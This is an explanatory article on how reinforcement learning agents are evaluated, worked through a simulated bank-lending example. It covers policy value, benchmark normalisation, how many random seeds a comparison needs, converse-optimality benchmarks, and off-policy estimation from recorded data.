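# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents: indirect measures, robustness benchmarks and fairness metrics

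## What is evaluated when a reinforcement learning agent is evaluated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent tries an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play chess and video games and that control robot arms. Because nobody has to show the agent correct actions, the method suits problems whose best solution is not known in advance. This also makes agents hard to assess, since evaluators have no list of right answers to check them against. Evaluators instead use indirect measures, such as an average score in a simulator or an estimate from old records.

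### A loan office as a decision process

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates a bank that uses an agent to approve or reject loan applications over time. The bank later learns whether the approved borrowers repaid. Each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a higher probability of repayment. The score rises by one if the borrower repays, falls by one if the borrower defaults, and stays the same if the agent rejects the application. The bank earns a(y − c), where a is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and c is the cost of making the loan. With c = 0.8, a repaid loan earns 0.2, a default loses 0.8 and a rejection earns 0, so one default cancels the gains from four repayments.

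The environment is everything the agent acts on but cannot set at will, here the applicants and the rules by which their scores change. The state describes the situation when the agent makes a decision, here the applicant's score. The simulation also records the applicant's demographic group, which matters for fairness. The actions are approving and rejecting, and the reward is the bank's gain or loss. An episode is one stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end, such as a year of applications. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. For example, a policy might approve every applicant with a score of 7 or higher, or approve an applicant with a score of 6 half the time.

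This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a distribution from which the first state is drawn. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. An applicant whose score has just fallen from 7 to 6 must therefore have the same prospects as one whose score has just risen from 5 to 6, which is a strong assumption about borrowers. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) calls it an oversimplification to let repayment depend on the score alone, since some people have low scores only because their credit history is short. The paper adds a hidden variable for how conscientious the applicant is.

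The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t months away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and one applicant, with a starting score of 7, applies in four consecutive months to an agent that approves scores of 7 or higher.

| Month t | Score | Outcome | Reward | Weight 0.9^t | Contribution |
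|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | repaid | +0.2 | 1.000 | +0.200 |
| 1 | 8 | repaid | +0.2 | 0.900 | +0.180 |
| 2 | 9 | default | −0.8 | 0.810 | −0.648 |
| 3 | 8 | repaid | +0.2 | 0.729 | +0.146 |

The return is −0.122. If the default had come in the last month instead, the return would have been −0.041, because discounting reduces later losses.

A different run of luck would have given a different figure under the same policy, so what describes the policy is the average over all the luck there could be. This is the policy value:

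J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the reward in month t and E stands for the expectation, the average over every episode the policy could produce in that environment, each weighted by its probability.

In a two-month example, an applicant starts with a score of 6. The probability of repayment is 0.78 at a score of 6 and 0.90 at a score of 7. A cautious policy that approves scores of 7 and above rejects the applicant both times, so its value is 0. A bolder policy approves scores of 6 and above. Its first loan loses money on average, since 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02. With probability 0.78, the borrower repays and moves up to 7, where the next loan earns 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 on average. After a default, the score falls to 5 and the agent rejects the applicant. The bolder policy's value is −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.78 × 0.10 = 0.050, which is higher than the cautious policy's.

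No single episode has a return of 0.050. The return is 0.38 if the borrower repays both loans, −0.52 if the borrower repays the first and defaults on the second, and −0.80 if the borrower defaults on the first. Ten episodes with seven of the first outcome, one of the second and two of the third have an average return of 0.054. If one of the seven borrowers had instead defaulted on the first loan, the average would be −0.064, and the bolder policy would rank below the cautious one.

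The exact sum was possible only because the example gave every probability. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can compute a policy's exact value when they know the environment's dynamics and there are few enough states and actions. Otherwise, they run the policy and average the returns it collects.

### Why there is no answer key

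A loan classifier, by comparison, is a program that predicts from an application whether the borrower will repay. To test it, the bank can take 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, hide the outcomes from the program, and count the correct predictions. The bank can test a second classifier on the same borrowers, and neither program's predictions affect which borrowers are in the test or whether they repaid.

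An agent's decisions change the conditions it is tested under. A lending agent that approves only applicants with scores of 7 or higher never produces a repayment or default by someone with a score of 5, and that person's score stays the same. A more generous agent observes those outcomes and also changes the scores, so after a few months the two agents face different applicants. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) extends this effect in a lending simulator where decisions alter people's wealth and the model then generates the next applicants. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the difficulty of fair comparison to this loop. The quality of the data an agent learns from depends on what it learned before, and safeguards such as separate training and test sets either take another form in reinforcement learning or do not exist.

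The reward also doesn't show what the right action would have been. A loss of 0.8 means that a loan went bad, but approving it was still a sound decision if the borrower had a 90 per cent chance of repaying. A rejection always brings a reward of 0, whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the bank can calculate its return exactly without learning which rejections were mistakes.

Rewards can also be delayed. In the two-month case, a grader who judged each decision by its immediate expected profit would mark the bolder policy's first approval as an error. That approval is profitable only through the higher score it makes possible, and whether it is profitable depends on what the agent does the next month. No answer key could list a fixed value for each action in such a problem, because an action's value depends on the policy that follows it.

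### An algorithm, a policy and a reward function

The claim that a loan agent performs well can refer to its trained policy, the learning algorithm that produced the policy, or the reward function it learned from. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is often unclear from published results which one is meant.

A bank about to deploy the system wants to know J(π) for one policy, in its own market, over the coming years. Before deployment, it can observe only how that policy performs in a test. Afterwards, it also has its own accounts, which record the single course of events that happened.

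A researcher who proposes a new method cares about the algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into policies. Patterson and colleagues use laboratory rats to explain the difference between an agent and an algorithm. An agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies. Experimenters test many rats to learn about the subspecies. Two agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random initial settings and then, by chance, have different experiences. In a computer simulation, the seed, a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, determines both. Echevarrieta and colleagues express this as a formula in which a method, an environment, a seed and a training time together yield one policy. They used 30 seeds for each environment, which gives 30 policies from one algorithm. The evaluator of an algorithm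 wants to know the full spread of values such policies would have, but sees only a sample.

A training run produces a long sequence of policies, some worse than earlier ones, so evaluating the run involves choosing one of them. Software packages differ in which policy they return. Stable Baselines3, a widely used library, returns the last one by default. Sample Factory, another library, returns the one with the best results over recent training episodes, which can include episodes from earlier policies. An algorithm may therefore receive different scores from the same run, depending on which policy is evaluated.

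Whether an algorithm is good also depends on where the agent learns. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes the quality of the final policy from the reward collected during learning. If the bank can train its agent in a simulator, only the final policy can lose it money. If the agent has to learn on live applicants, the bank also loses money on bad loans in the first months, and will want to know how large the losses get and how long the agent takes to earn them back. Researchers use both measures. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, averaged the returns over an entire training run, while Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used J of the policy that the algorithm returned at the end.

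The 2020 paper also distinguishes whether an algorithm beats its rivals on specific tasks after its developers have tuned it for them from whether it does well across many environments with little or no tuning. Tables of scores often don't separate the two. The second question is closer to what a bank with a new problem needs to know, and a win on the tuned tasks is weak evidence for it because tuning can build knowledge of those tasks into the algorithm.

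The reward function is a different kind of object because it does not act. In the loan office, it is the expression a(y − c), which someone chose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case where a designer holds the goal and another agent maximises the reward. By its definition, a reward function expresses the designer's goal when the designer prefers one policy to another exactly if the preferred policy has the higher expected total reward from some point in time onward. An evaluator of a reward function would like to establish that this condition holds.

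The policy value J cannot show whether the reward reflects what the bank wanted, because J is computed from that reward. Changing c from 0.8 to 0.5 in the four-month episode above raises the return from −0.12 to +0.91, though the agent's decisions and the borrower's repayments and defaults are the same. The lower cost also reduces the repayment probability at which a loan breaks even from 0.8 to 0.5, so an agent trained on it would learn to lend to riskier people. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the bank wanted, which cannot be determined from either return.

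Evaluators mostly train an agent on a reward function and observe the agent's behavior. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training an agent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how two reward functions rank a set of recorded episodes, because training policies in its environments was too resource-intensive. Both methods need a trusted reward function for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks.

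### Indirect measures and the chain of substitutions

An indirect measure is a quantity that someone observes in place of the one they want to know. Reported scores for reinforcement learning agents are nearly always indirect measures, and there are usually several substitutions between a score and the concern that prompted the measurement.

In the loan example, the bank wants to stay solvent, and its applicants want credit if they can repay it and fair consideration either way. The designer replaces these goals with a reward, which here is only the bank's profit, although *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019), which restates the 2018 lending model behind these score rules, also tracks the average change in credit score within each group. A reward can omit part of what people wanted or encourage something they did not want.

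The expected return in deployment, J(π) in the real market, then replaces the stream of rewards. Because it is an average, it can be high even when rare episodes ruin the bank or one group of applicants receives most of the refusals.

The bank cannot observe that expectation before it deploys the agent, so it uses the average return in a test instead. The test usually runs in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment. The nominal environment is the unmodified one in which engineers train or first test an agent. A policy that does well there may do badly once real borrowers or the wider economy differ from it.

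Finally, the average return in the test is an expectation over all seeds and episodes, which the evaluator estimates with the mean of a few runs. With so few runs, chance can make a worse policy or algorithm score higher than a better one.

Improving one link does not improve the others. Valdrighi and colleagues based the starting population of their lending simulation on real credit scores but assumed simple rules for how scores change afterwards. Running a million more episodes would estimate the average return under those rules more precisely, but it would not bring the rules closer to how borrowers behave. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending among other systems, states that its results are valid to the extent that its model of the environment is faithful. For this reason, it takes its parameters and dynamics from existing studies.

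## Average return: what a benchmark score shows about an agent

Researchers usually support a claim about a reinforcement learning algorithm with its score on a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks, test conditions and scoring rules. Jordan and colleagues (2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Of the 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91 per cent) compared the performance of two or more methods. Only 51 (35 per cent) had an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works.

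### How a score is made

To produce a score, a researcher trains the algorithm several times on each task, with a different seed each time, and averages the returns. One video game may award single points and another thousands, so the researcher normalises these averages to a common scale before averaging them across tasks.

A common way to normalise is the performance ratio:

(x − a) / (m − a)

Here x is the algorithm's score on the task, a is the lowest possible score, and m is the mean score of a baseline, which can be another algorithm or a human player. The ratio is 0 when the algorithm gets the lowest possible score and 1 when it matches the baseline's mean score.

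The choice of baseline can decide which algorithm comes first. In this invented example, the lowest possible score on both tasks is 0.

| | Maze | Balancing | Mean ratio, A as baseline | Mean ratio, B as baseline | Mean ratio, human as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm B | 20 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Human | 20 | 80 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

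Suppose agent A scores 10 in a maze and 80 in a balancing task, while agent B scores 20 and 40. If each score is divided by A's score on the same task, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and B leads with a mean of 1.25 to A's 1. Dividing by B's scores instead puts A ahead by the same margin. If the baseline is a human who scores 20 and 80, the agents tie at 0.75, and their order then depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the benchmark's designers add a second, nearly identical maze, mazes make up two thirds of the average and B leads by 0.83 to 0.67. A second balancing task would give A the same lead.

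In their 2020 paper, Jordan and colleagues looked for rules that no algorithm could exploit in this way. A geometric mean removes the dependence on the baseline (A and B would tie in every column), but using the ratio still means assuming that equal gains in score are equally hard to achieve. They proposed percentiles instead, where an algorithm's score on a task is the share of a reference algorithm's runs that did no better. A result that matches or beats 95 of 100 reference runs counts as 0.95.

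They set the weights using a game between two imaginary players. One player picks an algorithm and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and a baseline and wants a low one. The weights come from the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. With the performance ratios in the example, the second player would choose the maze with B as baseline half the time and balancing with A as baseline the other half. Both algorithms then score 0.75, so neither gains from a favourable choice of task or baseline. The 2024 paper calls these weights adversarial.

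Tuning also affects the score. Researchers often try many hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step) and report only runs with the best ones. Confidence intervals from those runs don't account for luck in the tuning. The 2020 experiment drew hyperparameters at random for each run, so that a score also reflected how hard the algorithm was to set up. It covered 11 algorithms and 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each pair. With good settings, all the algorithms came close to the optimum, and they differed mainly in how often learning failed. PPO, a widely used algorithm, ranked last, but its differences from eight of the others were not statistically significant even with 10,000 runs.

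### How many seeds a comparison needs

Patterson and colleagues show why the average over an algorithm's training runs can mislead. Their example is DQN, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a neural network, on the Mountain Car task. The mean time to reach the goal was about 425 steps, but a typical agent needed about 500 and some needed only 250.

Suppose that 70 per cent of agents need 500 steps and 30 per cent need 250, for a mean of 425. A researcher who trains three agents has a 34 per cent chance of getting three slow ones and reporting an average of 500. There is a 22 per cent chance that at least two will be fast, which makes the average 333 or lower. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different results for the same algorithm even if neither made a mistake.

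An earlier remedy was to report this uncertainty instead of a single number. In *RLiable*, Agarwal and Castro (2021) summarised methods they had proposed with co-authors for studies with few runs. Their confidence intervals use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment. A program draws runs at random from those recorded for each task, with some runs appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the overall score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed scores form the interval. For example, three runs on each of 26 Atari games give 78 scores to draw from.

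They also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, the eight normalised scores 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 12 have a mean of 1.9, which is higher than seven of them because of a single outlier. Their interquartile mean is 0.55. The interquartile mean also varies less between repetitions than the median does, so researchers need fewer runs to establish an improvement. However, it ignores the worst quarter of runs, which matter most to someone who needs reliable results. Measures of variability and tail risk, which belong with robustness, keep that information.

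When Agarwal and Castro applied these methods to published results, several claims looked weaker. On Procgen, which tests whether agents cope with new game levels, some algorithms announced as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent probability of beating the older algorithm. On a set of simulated control tasks, the intervals of most algorithms overlapped heavily. Agarwal and Castro did not think more runs were a realistic answer, because five runs on each of 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

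Their remedy works only if bootstrap intervals are reliable when runs are few. Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments, including grid worlds, Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task. They ran each pair of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times, for a total of about 37 million runs, and treated the results as the true distributions. To imitate ordinary studies, they then drew 1,000 sets of runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and computed 95 per cent intervals from each set. They could then count the sets in which at least one interval missed the true score. With a sound method, this should happen in no more than 5 per cent of sets.

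The number of seeds needed depended on the weights:

- With equal weights, the main text puts the threshold at more than 100 seeds per pair, although the caption to the same results gives 50.
- With adversarial weights for both tasks and baselines, about 10 seeds were enough, but only because the intervals were so wide that they could not separate the algorithms.
- With adversarial weights for the tasks alone, the caption gives 100.

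The paper advises against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds in general benchmarks. Highly cited studies have often used one, three or five seeds.

Reliable intervals can still be too wide to be useful. At 100 seeds, their average width was 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial weights, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one algorithm was ahead on every task. Adding environments made the best algorithm easier to identify. Comparing fewer algorithms usually helped too, except when the leading ones were close.

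The 2020 experiment had found a similar problem. Bootstrap intervals missed the true value in 11.2 per cent of studies with 10 runs per pair and in 8.4 per cent with 100. A more cautious method never missed, but it detected no difference between algorithms until there were 10,000 runs. Both experiments averaged over all runs, so they do not show how many seeds an interquartile mean would need.

### The argument for testing how an algorithm works

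From these results, Jordan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores should not be the only evidence for a new algorithm. Their argument has five premises:

1. To show that one algorithm is the best, a researcher needs intervals that contain the true scores as often as they should and that do not overlap.
2. Even in small environments, this can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm on each task.
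3. Larger benchmarks cost much more per run, and their cost is rising, so few researchers can afford that many seeds.
4. A correct ranking shows which algorithm did best but not why, and designers need to know why in order to build better ones.
5. Researchers can choose questions about how an algorithm works that fit the computing power they have.

They conclude that researchers should also run controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Researchers would then use benchmarks mainly to check that an idea still works outside those experiments.

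The premise that many runs take too much compute is strong for large simulators. At the 2021 rate for Atari, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 processor-days for a single algorithm, or about 55 years on one processor. The premise is weaker for small environments, where the 2020 team found 10,000 runs per pair manageable in a fast programming language. The number of runs needed also depends on the claim, since ranking eight similar algorithms takes far more runs than showing that one is much better than another.

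The 2024 paper studied exploration, or how an agent learns about rarely visited parts of its environment, to show what a controlled test can add. The agent moved through a grid of four rooms with two goals, one ten steps away and worth 5, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. One method gave the agent a bonus of β/√n for an action it had taken n times in that state, so the bonus was larger for less familiar actions. Another method started each episode in a random state, with rarely visited states more likely to be chosen.

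The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times. With a β of 5, the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonuses had shrunk. With a very low β, it tended to settle for the nearer goal. Changing the starting state made the agent spend more time in the far room at every setting they tried and improved the policy across more of the grid. A benchmark with a single β would have shown which method scored higher at that setting, but a different β could have reversed the result.

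These findings come from a small grid, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to agents with large neural networks. The paper suggests that researchers who can do only one long run could pause it, briefly try different exploration methods from the same point, and compare the effects. This comparison measures a method's effect at one stage of one agent's training, so it supports a narrower claim than most researchers want to make.

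### Keeping the benchmark but reading it task by task

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, agrees that the field has focused too much on performance, but he thinks established benchmarks are still useful if researchers understand what they contain and look at each task separately. He uses the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of about 60 Atari games that many researchers consider exhausted because agents already exceed human scores. He values it because researchers know it well, and because professional designers made the games for people, so the tasks were not designed to suit a particular research idea.

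Much of Castro's paper is about details that can change a score without appearing in an algorithm's description. In games with several lives, for instance, an episode can end when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Two common software libraries use the first rule by default and two others use the second, and he shows that the choice can greatly affect DQN's results. Many programs also cut every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so rewards of 1 and 1,000 become identical. The reported score uses the original points and leaves out the discount factor, so it usually differs from the quantity the agent learned to maximise.

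He also compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm built on it, on several subsets of the games, with five seeds per game. The ranking changed greatly with the subset. He therefore recommends reporting results game by game and relying less on the overall average, though he had earlier recommended the interquartile mean for such averages. He also recommends tuning algorithms on one set of games and comparing them on another, and stating the discount factors and length of training used.

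Reading results by game avoids the problem in the invented table because it requires no choice of weights. It also shows where an algorithm fails, which an average can hide. But it does not reduce the number of seeds needed, and it creates more comparisons. If two algorithms were equally good on all 60 games and a researcher tested each game at the usual 5 per cent level, about three games would show a significant difference by chance. Castro also asks for confidence intervals and full distributions, but these remain uncertain with five seeds per game. His approach is therefore better for finding patterns that deserve a controlled test than for proving one algorithm superior.

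### Measuring the distance from the best possible policy

Running more seeds doesn't show how close the best algorithm is to optimal, because in most benchmarks nobody knows the optimal policy. Scores only show how an agent performs relative to other agents or people, so the top-ranked algorithm may still be far from optimal. Even the human baseline for Atari comes from a single tester employed by DQN's developers.

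Researchers can calculate the optimum in a small grid, but in most tasks with continuous movement the calculation is too large. Converse optimality avoids this calculation. The designer first chooses the lowest achievable cost from each state, then constructs an environment in which those values are correct. Control engineers usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

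A one-dimensional example shows the method. The state s is a machine's distance from its target, and the action a is a push. Each step has a cost of 0.74s² + a², which penalizes both distance and effort, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants the lowest achievable total cost from state s to be V*(s) = 2s². The next state will be f(s) + a, and the designer has to find f, where f(s) is the state the machine would drift to without a push.

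The optimal cost has to satisfy the Bellman equation, which states that it equals the cost of the best action now plus the discounted optimal cost from the next state:

2s² = 0.74s² + min over a of [ a² + 0.9 × 2 × (f(s) + a)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best push, a = −(9/14) f(s). The expression in brackets then equals (9/14) f(s)², so the equation becomes 1.26s² = (9/14) f(s)². This gives f(s)² = 1.96s², and the designer can choose f(s) = 1.4s. Without a push, the machine moves 40 per cent further from its target at each step. The optimal push is −0.9s, which halves the distance. The costs confirm the result, since 0.74 + 0.81 + 1.8 × 0.25 = 2.

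An evaluator can now measure a trained policy against the optimum. Suppose one algorithm learns to push with −0.5s and another with −0.4s. Starting from s = 1, their total costs are 3.65 and 9. An ordinary benchmark would show the first as a clear winner. The optimality gap, the excess cost divided by the optimal cost, shows that it still costs 83 per cent more than necessary, because (3.65 − 2)/2 = 0.83. The second algorithm's gap is 3.5. (Agarwal and Castro also use the term "optimality gap", but for the shortfall from a chosen target such as the human score.)

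*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments with random noise. With a quadratic cost, noise that averages zero adds a constant to the optimal cost and leaves the optimal action unchanged. In the example, f(s) = −1.4s would also have worked. With more dimensions, the designer has many more choices, because rotating the drift by a state-dependent amount doesn't break the equation. The rotation makes the environment nonlinear and harder to learn, but the designer still knows the optimal solution, which is not given to the learning algorithm. A program then checks the Bellman equation at many points and simulates the optimal policy to confirm that the system stays stable.

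In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested five standard algorithms on a simulated robot arm and a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. They added a task modelled on a four-rotor aircraft and another whose optimal action jumps at a boundary. The table gives the mean optimality gaps, where 0 is optimal and 1 means twice the optimal cost.

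| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, fixed start | Vehicle | Aircraft | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 64.6 | 15.8 | 0.59 | 5.14 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| TD3 | 58.5 | 1,530 | 12,200 | 0.76 | 5.04 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 | 2.18 | 1.18 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 | 1.44 | 12.97 |

No algorithm is best on every task. TD3 has the smallest gap on the arm with varied starting positions, but one of the largest when the arm always starts in the same place. The gaps also show how far each algorithm is from the optimum, which a ranking would not. On the arm with varied starts, even the best algorithm's cost was about 60 times the optimum, while on the aircraft task the best algorithms came within about 60 per cent of it.

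Several of these comparisons are less certain than they appear in the table. On the arm with varied starts, the 95 per cent interval for TD3 runs from 36 to 86 and the one for SAC from 46 to 347, so it is unclear which did better. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that PPO and A2C had much more training on the vehicle than the other three, which partly explains PPO's lead. Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO as near the optimum there, although its gap of 15.8 means its cost was almost 17 times the optimum. The description fits PPO's regret better. Regret is the discounted sum of the excess costs at each step, and PPO's was about 3, compared with 594 or more for the others.

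The paper is also inconsistent about the abrupt-switch results. Its text excludes one of five configurations because it fails the test for a known optimum, but the caption to the results includes it. If the averages include that configuration, the last column partly measures distance from a value that may not be the optimum.

A known optimum also lets researchers compare results across environments whose raw returns are on different scales and so not directly comparable, because they can measure each result relative to that environment's own best cost. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers generated 160 unstable control problems and trained PPO on 80 of them with each of two versions of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the neural network. The variance of the results was 2.59 times as large with one version as with the other, a difference very unlikely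 to be due to chance.

So far, the method covers a limited range of tasks. The main construction requires continuous states and actions, quadratic costs, and pushes whose effect on the next state is proportional to their size. The noise must average zero and be independent from one step to the next. The 2026 extensions allow some nonlinear actuators and optimal policies with sudden jumps, though the worked example with jumps has only two dimensions. They also cover tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state, if the designer builds in a compact summary of everything the agent needs to remember. In such tasks, the evaluator can separate the performance an agent loses through poor learning from the performance any agent would lose because information is missing.

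The method has to construct an environment's rules, so it does not cover Atari games or most existing simulators, whose rules are already fixed. It does not cover the loan office either, because the agent there chooses between approval and rejection, and the chance of repayment depends on the applicant's score. However, the loan office's optimum is easy to calculate directly, since there are only ten scores and the probabilities are known. The constructed environments also have no built-in connection to any real arm, vehicle or market. A small optimality gap shows that an algorithm can solve a certain kind of mathematical problem, but Ouerdane and colleagues state that it does not show the agent is ready for deployment.

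## Estimating how a policy will perform without deploying it

The scores in the previous section came from running agents in the environments they were built for, often thousands of times. A hospital cannot test a treatment policy this way because clinicians would have to follow its recommendations with real patients, which could be unsafe (Tang and Wiens, 2023, *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*). A bank that tests a lending policy loses money on each bad loan. A robot arm's failures usually harm nobody, but a fair test is slow and expensive because it takes many attempts with different objects and layouts.

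To estimate a policy's performance without deploying it, evaluators have to rely on records of past decisions or on a simulator. Records come from the real world, but a different policy produced them. Running the new policy in a simulator avoids that problem, but the simulator only imitates the real world.

### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from data recorded while another policy was acting. Many of its methods build on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the policy that recorded them.

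Call the new policy π and the recorded policy b. The probability that π produces a particular episode h is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and each change of state that follows:

P_π(h) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

If G(h) is the return of episode h, the policy value is J(π) = Σ P_π(h) G(h), summed over all possible episodes. The records follow the probabilities P_b(h) instead, so the next step is to multiply and divide by P_b(h):

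J(π) = Σ P_b(h) × [P_π(h) / P_b(h)] × G(h)

This is an average over the episodes that the recorded policy produces, with each return multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The starting state and the changes of state have the same probabilities under both policies, because a borrower's chance of repaying doesn't depend on which policy approved the loan. These terms cancel, and only the action probabilities remain:

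w(h) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The evaluator can therefore multiply each recorded return by its weight and take the average, without knowing how the environment works.

The two-month loan example from the first section shows that this gives the right answer. The applicant starts with a score of 6, and the new policy approves scores of 6 and above. Suppose the bank's old policy decided every application by tossing a coin. An episode in which both decisions match the new policy's has a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 4, and any other episode has a weight of 0.

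| Recorded episode | Share of records | Weight | Return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid, approved and repaid | 0.1755 | 4 | +0.38 | +0.267 |
| Approved and repaid, approved and defaulted | 0.0195 | 4 | −0.52 | −0.041 |
| Approved and defaulted, then rejected | 0.0550 | 4 | −0.80 | −0.176 |
| All others | 0.7500 | 0 | any | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.050, the value that the first section calculated from the known probabilities.

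The method only works if the recorded policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. A bank that always rejected applicants with a score of 5 has no repayments or defaults from them to reweight. This missing data also affects fairness metrics. The evaluator also has to know the probabilities in b. A bank with an automated policy can look them up, but a hospital has to estimate them from what its doctors did.

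The records must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. If the records leave out how sick each patient was, treatment can appear to increase the risk of death when it in fact lowers that risk. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses that no statistical test can confirm that the records include all such factors, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether they do.

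### How many records are left

Even when these conditions hold, long episodes can leave little usable data. Suppose the policy being evaluated is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state, and makes 10 decisions per episode. If the recorded policy chose the same action half the time at each step, the probability that a whole episode matches is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A set of 10,000 recorded episodes then yields about 10 usable ones, each with a weight of 1,024. With 20 decisions per episode, the chance of finding even one match is about 1 per cent.

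The number of matches also varies by chance and could easily be 7 or 13. If every episode had a return of 1, importance sampling would estimate the policy value at 0.72 with 7 matches and at 1.33 with 13. Weighted importance sampling avoids this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It gives 1 in both cases and never produces an estimate outside the range of the recorded returns, but it is biased when there are few records. Another variant, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the ratios for decisions up to that point, since later decisions cannot affect earlier rewards. This doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, as when the outcome is whether a patient survives.

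Evaluators use the effective sample size to summarise how much information the weighted records carry:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If ten weights are 1,024 and the rest are zero, the effective sample size is (10 × 1,024)² / (10 × 1,024²) = 10. A single large weight can also make the effective sample size small, even if no weight is zero. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / (99 + 10,000), or about 4.

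In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after strokes, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent. A commonly recommended minimum is 10 per cent, according to the study. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14.

The most direct remedy is to evaluate a policy that is closer to the recorded one. If the two policies agreed 90 per cent of the time at each of the 10 steps, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses a milder version called softening, which mixes a small share of the clinicians' estimated behaviour into the new policy so that one disagreement no longer reduces an episode's weight to zero. In the example with 10 decisions, mixing in 10 per cent would raise the effective sample size from about 10 to about 26. The estimate then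 applies to the softened policy, which a hospital might not intend to use.

### Estimating values from single steps

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need whole episodes that match. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. This function has to satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

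Here s′ is the next state, and the sum covers the actions a′ that the new policy might take there. A program starts with an arbitrary guess for Q. For each recorded step, it adds the observed reward to the discounted value that the current guess assigns to the observed next state. It then fits a new function to these totals and repeats the process until the function settles. The estimate of J(π) is the average value that the final function assigns to the recorded starting states.

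In the loan example, suppose a borrower with a score of 6 repaid and moved up to 7, and the old policy then rejected their second application. Importance sampling gives this episode a weight of 0. Fitted Q evaluation can still use it to learn what follows an approval at 6, and can learn the value of an approval at 7 from other borrowers. With enough records, it would estimate the same value of 0.050 for the approval at 6.

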